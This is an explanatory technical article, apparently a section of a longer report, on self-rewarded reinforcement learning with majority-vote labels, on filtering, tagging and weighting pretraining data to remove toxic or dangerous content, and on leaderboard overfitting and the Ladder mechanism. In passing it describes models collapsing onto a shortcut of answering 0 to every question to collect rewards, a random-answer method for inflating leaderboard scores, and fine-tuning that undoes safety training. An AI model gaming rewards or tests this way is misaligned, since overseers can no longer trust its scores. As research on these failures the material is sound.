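A second test changed the pattern of errors but not their number. When the researchers flipped 20% of the true rewards at random for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the estimated cosine stayed at 1.01. Random flips shrink the average update, just as they shrink a preference, but don't change its direction. When they instead flipped 20% by a rule based on response length, the cosine fell to 0.29. With 31% flipped by that rule, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the true one.

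Rounding to the majority vote also worked slightly better than sampling in this test, with a cosine of 0.997 compared with 0.96 for rewarding agreement with one randomly chosen response. A random vote favours common answers on every question, so its errors share a pattern, while a majority vote gives wrong rewards only on questions where the leading answer is wrong.

### Why the final models still differ

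Although the updates were similar, true labels produced a better model than voted labels. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a single response on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 percentage points with voted labels and 26.2 with true ones. The gap was larger for a majority vote over 64 responses, whose accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voted labels and to 84.5% with true ones. With voted labels, the model mainly learned to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting.

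Small errors that persist from step to step may explain part of the gap. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the true signal. The errors therefore accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Using twice as many questions per step did not clearly close the gap, so random variation within each batch is unlikely to be the main cause.

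Twenty steps is also far fewer than other models took to collapse. The averaging argument is compatible with those collapses, because a habit of answering 0 is an error common to every question. The argument may also explain why Lin and colleagues saw so few newly solved problems. They trained repeatedly on small test sets, where the same wrong labels can keep recurring, while Wilson and colleagues drew from a large and varied dataset.

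Whether majority-vote rewards help also depends on the starting model. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only models with extra mathematical pretraining improved with these rewards. Llama-3.2-3B did not improve until the researchers had trained it on worked reasoning, and training it on final solutions alone was not enough.

### Stopping early and choosing the questions

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, and they could identify that step with true answers for 1% of the DAPO problems.

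Another experiment kept only the third of DAPO problems on which the original model's answers agreed most. This filter uses the size of the majority, which the voted label discards. The model trained for three passes through the selected problems without collapsing, and its accuracy was comparable to that of a model trained with true answers on the whole dataset. But the filter removes the hardest problems and can keep wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

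### Taking the label from somewhere else

Another approach is to take labels from a source that the latest update can't easily change. Shafayat and colleagues collected votes from the original model once and used them throughout training. This prevented the collapse and gave about the same accuracy as self-rewarded training at its best. But fixed labels can't improve as the model does, and Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model delivered much less of the true update than fresh votes.

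In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested two alternatives. In the first, another model rephrases each question. The majority answer to the rephrased version becomes the label for the original, and vice versa. In the second, the votes come from a slowly changing copy of the model, whose weights are a running average of the trained model's weights. They also combined the two.

The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and the other two tests are harder.

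| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.2% | 71.2% | 21.1% |
| Plain majority vote | 64.1% | 73.4% | 40.8% |
| Votes on rephrased questions | 75.9% | 73.8% | 43.8% |
| Votes from a slowly updated copy | 91.9% | 77.8% | 48.5% |
| Both | 90.5% | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| True answers | 85.1% | 83.6% | 52.9% |

The slowly updated copy helped most, keeping training stable on both this dataset and MATH. With rephrasing alone, training still collapsed on this dataset, though not on MATH. A model that answers 0 to everything also answers 0 to a rephrased question, so rephrasing can make that shortcut harder to find but can't rule it out.

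When Zhang and colleagues froze the copy instead of updating it, the accuracy of its labels stayed nearly flat, and Qwen3-8B-Base scored 88.4% on GSM8K rather than 94.0%. With plain majority voting, label accuracy rose briefly and then fell almost to zero.

### Changing how the vote affects training

Lin and colleagues' remedy, TTRL-Guard, tracks how often each problem's majority answer changes. While the answer is unstable, the method reduces the reward and gives a little credit to common minority answers. If a disputed problem later settles on one answer, the method skips some updates on that problem. In Llama-3.2-3B, TTRL-Guard cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0% and raised average accuracy across four tests from 24.1% to 29.2%. Average accuracy rose by about two to three percentage points in two Qwen models.

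Yang and colleagues instead gave less weight to questions whose responses contained very few different answers. This change and weighting votes by the model's confidence together raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on three tests from 51.6% to 53.3%. *Don't Peek at the Answer* blocks updates on the words of the final answer, so training can change only the reasoning before it.

None of these methods can distinguish a confident mistake from a confident correct answer. *TRUER* (2026) found that, late in one training run, 82% of reward errors were rewards for wrong answers, and the rest were missed rewards for right ones. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses the vote only to propose an answer, which earns a reward if it passes an outside proof check. Its best version performed about as well as training with true answers. When the check failed, giving no reward did 4.8 percentage points better on average than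 rewarding the majority answer anyway, which did worse than plain majority voting.

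## What is gained by reporting only whether a score clears a threshold?

A proof check gives a pass or fail, but most classifiers and tests produce a score. Developers often keep only whether that score clears a threshold, as with the factuality reward cut at 0.5. They also commonly use thresholds to remove training text that a model shouldn't learn from, which is simple but treats borderline and extreme cases alike. Another common use is in repeated testing, where reporting only improvements above a threshold makes it harder to overfit to the test by matching accidental features of its examples.

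### Filtering, tagging and weighting

Suppose a classifier scores every passage in a pretraining dataset, and the developer doesn't want the model to write toxic text. There are three main ways to use the scores:

- Filtering discards every document that scores below a cut-off and trains normally on the rest.
- Tagging keeps all the text but puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each passage, depending on the cut-off. When the finished model writes, the developer starts it off with the "good" marker.
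- Weighting multiplies each passage's contribution to training by exp(score / β), where β controls how quickly the weight changes with the score.

Filtering and tagging use one bit of the score, while weighting uses all of it. In an early comparison, the one-bit methods did better. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) trained models with 124 million parameters to avoid toxic text, to avoid personal information, or to follow a style guide for Python code. A classifier gave the models' writing an average toxicity score of 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after training with tagging. Filtering was the best or second-best method at reducing unwanted text, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method. Weighting reduced unwanted text only slightly and still made the models noticeably less capable.

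The shape of the weights may explain this. In the toxicity task, the score was minus the probability that a passage was toxic. At β = 1, a passage with a 90% chance of being toxic keeps 41% of the weight of a clean one, so the model still learns to imitate it. At β = 0.1, its weight falls to about 0.01%, but a passage with only a 10% chance of being toxic also falls to 37%. A cut-off at 50% would remove the first passage and leave the second alone. (If scores had no upper limit, one overrated passage could also dominate training, much as heavy-tailed reward errors can.)

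Tagging discards detail in the score but none of the text, so the model can still learn facts and grammar from passages it shouldn't imitate. This may be why it reduced ability less than filtering did. However, Korbak's later thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), points out that the two methods also differed in how much text they applied the cut-off to, with filtering using whole documents and tagging using smaller pieces.

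### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering has since become common practice. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal information from pretraining data, followed by safety training. Several experiments have measured how well filtering keeps a model from learning dangerous facts.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With a cut-off of 0.939, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these topics fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would get 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance. Its general abilities did not drop significantly.

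*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) got a larger effect from a blunter filter, which removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter model did about as well on unrelated subjects as one trained on unfiltered data. It also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, whereas a few hundred steps can usually undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining. But the model could still use the missing information when a prompt included it.

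Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, applied the cut-off to individual tokens instead of documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

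The document classifier scored higher than the token classifier on its own test, but its greater accuracy did not make up for classifying whole documents instead of tokens. If a long article contains one dangerous paragraph, a developer who has only one label for the article must either keep that paragraph or discard the whole article.

### When removing bad examples backfires

Filtering has worked less well against harmful behaviour than against harmful knowledge. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) rated web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after some further training on mathematics, which often weakens a model's refusals.

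| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding rewritten versions of text rated 1–3 | 33.6% |
| Adding refusals based on text rated 4–5 | 25.1% |
| Adding lessons on why such content is harmful | 20.0% |
| Adding tags to harmful passages | about 8% |

Training only on the safest text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest this is because a model trained without harmful content doesn't learn how to respond to it. The timing of the tags also mattered. A model with standard pretraining that was given the tags only during fine-tuning complied about 30% of the time.

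O'Brien and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the different results. Knowledge of a laboratory technique is precise and comes from a few documents, so removing them removes the knowledge. But a model can learn to be rude or to go along with harmful requests from ordinary text, because these tendencies require no precise knowledge.

More recent work also found a better use for harmful documents than deleting them. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used the same 0–5 scale with a cut-off of 3, which covered 5.5% of the tokens in their dataset. They inserted short comments into these documents and into an equal amount of harmless text. In the comments, an AI assistant reflected on the content in light of a set of principles. Their three-billion-parameter models resisted attempts to bypass their safety training better than a model that learned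 nothing from the harmful documents.

Filtering images has similar limits. *No Safe Dose* (2026) removed every training image that any of its judges found suspicious, but the image generators still produced some unsafe pictures. Fine-tuning on only safe images then made unsafe pictures more common.

### What a cut-off discards

The detail that a cut-off discards matters little if the developer can only keep or drop each document and all mistakes are equally bad. It matters more if the developer has other options, as Maini and colleagues did when they rewrote moderately harmful text but turned the worst text into refusals.

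A score can also fail to reflect severity before anyone applies a cut-off. Suppose a classifier gives one document a 30% chance of explaining how to make a dangerous virus, and another a 90% chance of containing mild swearing. A 50% cut-off keeps the first and removes the second, although the first is the greater risk. Averaging can also hide severity, because a document with one violent threat among 100 harmless sentences can have a lower average toxicity than a document that is slightly rude throughout.

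A strict cut-off mostly harms knowledge of borderline subjects. Chen and colleagues found that aggressive filtering mainly hurt knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly reduced knowledge of biology, which is close to medicine, but didn't noticeably affect more distant subjects. They also tried removing between 3% and 50% of tokens. With a strict cut-off, even a poor classifier could remove most medical knowledge, and a large enough model could relearn much of the rest from the remaining text, but performance still fell in all areas.

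### When the scores or the data change

A small change in a score barely changes a weight based on it, but can reverse a decision based on a threshold. Suppose a classifier scores harmful articles at 0.95 and equally harmful forum posts at 0.85. With a threshold of 0.939, the developer removes the articles and keeps the posts.

Chen and colleagues may have had this kind of problem. They tested several classifiers on synthetic documents, and the best was a large language model with written instructions. But when they added it to their filter as a second step, the filter stopped working, and the trained model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without filtering. They suggest this happened because real documents differed from the synthetic ones. Anthropic noticed a similar gap when it deployed a classifier to monitor conversations with its models about nuclear topics. Real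 conversations were often ambiguous in ways that the synthetic examples had not captured.

A cut-off can also go wrong when the classifier stays the same but harmful documents become rarer. Suppose a classifier flags 98% of harmful documents and 2% of harmless ones.

| Harmful share of the data | Share of the data removed | Harmful share of what is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.8% | 72% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 20% |
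| 0.05% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

In the last row, the filter still catches nearly all the harmful documents, but almost everything it removes is harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a real filter that caught 98% of its targets and removed more than 8% of the training data, but only 44% of what it flagged was a target.

The meaning of a score also depends on how common harmful examples are in the data. If a classifier learned from an even mix of harmful and harmless examples, a calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds that an example is harmful are 9 to 1. If only 1% of the real data is harmful, those odds must be multiplied by 1/99, which gives a probability of about 8%. Rathi and Radford trained their classifier on an even mix, but chose its cut-off using a sample of the actual pretraining data. A developer who stores only whether each score cleared the cut-off, and not the score itself,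 has to run the classifier again to move the cut-off when the data change.

### A leaderboard that reports only clear improvements

Thresholds can also limit what someone learns from a test. In a machine learning competition, participants submit predictions for examples whose labels are hidden, and a leaderboard reports their scores. They use those scores to improve their next submissions, and so gradually gain information about the hidden labels.

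*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how repeated submissions can inflate a leaderboard score. Suppose a participant submits 1,000 lists of random yes-or-no answers to a test with 4,000 hidden labels. By luck, about half the lists score above 50%. The participant keeps those lists and takes their majority answer to each question. Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and voting combines these small advantages. By a normal approximation, the final list scores about 61% on the leaderboard, but it would score only 50% on new questions.

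This method uses just one bit from each score, namely whether it was above 50%, so rounding the scores isn't enough to stop it. Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, also limits how often participants learn anything new. It measures the loss, such as the share of wrong answers, and works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a margin, η.
2. For each submission, the leaderboard calculates the loss on the hidden labels.
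3. If the loss beats the best reported loss by more than η, the leaderboard reports the new loss, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best.

Suppose the margin is 0.01 and the best reported loss is 0.20. A submission with a loss of 0.195 doesn't change the leaderboard, because it beats the record by less than the margin. If the next submission has a loss of 0.187, the leaderboard rounds it to 0.19 and reports it as the new best. A later submission must then have a loss below 0.18 to change the result.

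Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the reported best loss is very likely to stay close to the true best loss. For k submissions and n hidden labels, the error is at most about

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

up to a constant factor. This holds even if participants base each submission on all the earlier replies. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n), which rises much faster with the number of submissions.

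The Ladder works because most replies carry very little information. The reported loss can fall by the margin η only about 1/η times, so a record of when it fell and to what values is enough to reconstruct every reply. With η = 0.01, the proof needs about 2,200 bits to describe any history of 10,000 submissions, and about 2,900 bits for a million. If every reply could be an arbitrary yes or no, these histories would take 10,000 and a million bits respectively.

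In their experiments, Blum and Hardt used a variant that sets its own margin, requiring an improvement larger than random variation would typically produce. It has no proven guarantee, but it largely resisted the random-answer method. They also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition on the website Kaggle. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's own, with a few swaps in the top ten and no statistically significant differences. This suggests that the Ladder sacrificed little accuracy, but because participants had hardly overfitted in that competition, it doesn't show that the Ladder prevents overfitting in practice.

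*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improves the guarantee by adding random noise to both the comparison and the reported score. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes about 5.7 times as many labels rather than eight times. Hardt also proves that no leaderboard can beat the original rate if it always reports values close to the measured loss, as the Ladder does. The noise helps because it hides the influence of individual test examples.

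### Counting what the replies can reveal

Limiting the number of bits in each reply limits how much overfitting is possible. Suppose an optimiser, which could be a person or a training algorithm, receives k replies of b bits each and then makes a final submission. If its strategy is fixed, the replies determine that submission. Each reply can take 2^b values, so there are at most 2^(kb) possible sequences of replies, and therefore at most that many possible final submissions.

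These candidates don't depend on which examples happened to be in the test set. For any one of them, Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of its test score differing from its true average score by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2ε²n), if scores lie between 0 and 1. The chance that this happens to any of the candidates is at most the sum of the individual chances:

2^(kb) × 2 × exp(−2ε²n)

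Setting this equal to δ, the acceptable chance of failure, and solving for ε gives

ε = √((kb × ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

With many replies, the first term dominates, so the possible error grows roughly as √(kb/n). The table gives the bound for a test with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence.

| Number of replies | One bit per reply | Ten bits per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
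| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 | no useful limit |

Cutting each reply from ten bits to one therefore lowers the bound as much as allowing a tenth as many replies. The bound is for the worst case, and with 100 one-bit replies the random-answer method would inflate the score by about 0.02, compared with the bound of 0.06. But that inflation also grows as √(k/n), so in general no bound for one-bit replies can grow at a slower rate.

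### What the bound leaves out

The bound limits the gap between a submission's score on this test set and its average score on new examples from the same source. It doesn't cover a flaw that the grader has on every example, such as overrating long answers, because that flaw raises scores on new examples too. A larger test set doesn't reduce the flaw, just as it doesn't reduce an error that all annotators share. Hiding the scores can slow a determined search for the flaw but doesn't remove it.

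Reinforcement learning also involves too many replies for the bound to be useful. A run of 1,000 steps with 512 pass/fail verdicts per step provides 512,000 bits. If all of them depended on the same 10,000 hidden examples, the formula would give a possible error of 4.2, which is meaningless for scores between 0 and 1. Bringing it back to 0.06 would take about 50 million examples.
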